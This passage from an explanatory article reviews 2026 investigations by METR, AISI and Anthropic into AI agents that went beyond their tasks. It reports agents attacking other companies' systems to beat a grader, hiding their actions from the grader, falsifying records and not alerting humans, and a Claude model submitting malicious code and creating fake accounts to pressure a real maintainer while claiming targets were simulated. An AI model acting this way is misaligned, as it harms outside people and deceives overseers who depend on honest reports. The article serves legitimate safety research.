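It is less clear whether each agent cared only about its own score. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to gain information for the rest. But several of these believed the grader would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still hoped to pass, called off an experiment because it might spoil the agent's own result. However, agents often shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and METR didn't notice them trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. One researcher pointed out that agents had learned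 in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this without any concern for the group, but METR's investigation didn't cover training.

The agents also knew that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

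The agents put much more effort into disguising their actions from the grader than into disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but perhaps they didn't expect the grader to read their reasoning. If so, the reasoning is better evidence than the rest of the record despite their attempts at deception, much as an embezzler's private diary is better evidence than the accounts.

METR reports other limitations. It spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. This model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that it was being deceptive. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though all the falsifications METR found were small tests.

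Most importantly, METR couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. An obvious test would have been to tell the agents how the grading really worked. Agents that wanted only a high score should then have submitted their answers and stopped, while those that wanted access to other companies' systems for its own sake should have carried on. Instead, METR had to rely on what the agents had written.

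### Replaying an attack on a real project

Investigators could rerun the model after another incident that month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though nobody came to harm.

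In its first report, in August, AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but it couldn't be certain when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. A report on a single incident can prove that a system is capable of something, which is valuable when people had assumed that it wasn't. It can also suggest motives for others to test, but it can't show how common the behaviour is or which feature of the situation caused it.

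Counting helps with the first of these problems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Those runs had internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off, so we can't apply the figure to ordinary use. Counts also depend on how well people search the records. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of other tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems, then found a fourth among records the search had missed.

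Finding the cause takes experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the incident for AISI. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful.

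If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, correcting this belief should have stopped the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues repeatedly edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

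Mythos 5 may not have absorbed the correction. It often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, so it might just have been bad at telling tests from reality. If so, we would expect it sometimes to make the opposite mistake and argue wrongly that a simulated person was real. According to The Indian Express, it never did. AISI describes this pattern as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task.

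Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. If nearly every target a model meets in training is simulated, it may learn to assume that all of them are. It will then mistake real targets for simulated ones, but not the reverse, whatever its objective. But that assumption should also affect its answers to direct questions, and in those answers it often recognised the harm.

The result makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour. Changing what an agent believes, as Højmark and colleagues did, doesn't reveal what it wants if its goal also determines what it believes. Mythos 5's attacks may mean that it is indifferent to harming strangers when it is pursuing a task, or that it cares but convinces itself each time that there is no problem.

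Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems at odds with the DeepMind researchers' decision not to read much into Gemini's resistance because it suspected it was facing a puzzle. But Gemini stopped resisting once it had clear instructions, so confusion was a good explanation of its earlier resistance, whereas Mythos 5 carried on after it had learned that its target was real, so its talk of simulation looks more like an excuse. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini received an instruction and Mythos 5 received a fact about its target, and a model that ignores such a fact might still obey an instruction.

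Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, but their frequency varies widely between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than nine runs in 43 partly because these runs began after the model had already gone most of the way towards an attack. Newer models aren't always safer. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

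Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may have taught the newer models to respect limits, or they may have been more aware that someone was evaluating them. To settle the disagreement, investigators would need a test that the models mistake for real work, or records of their behaviour during real work.
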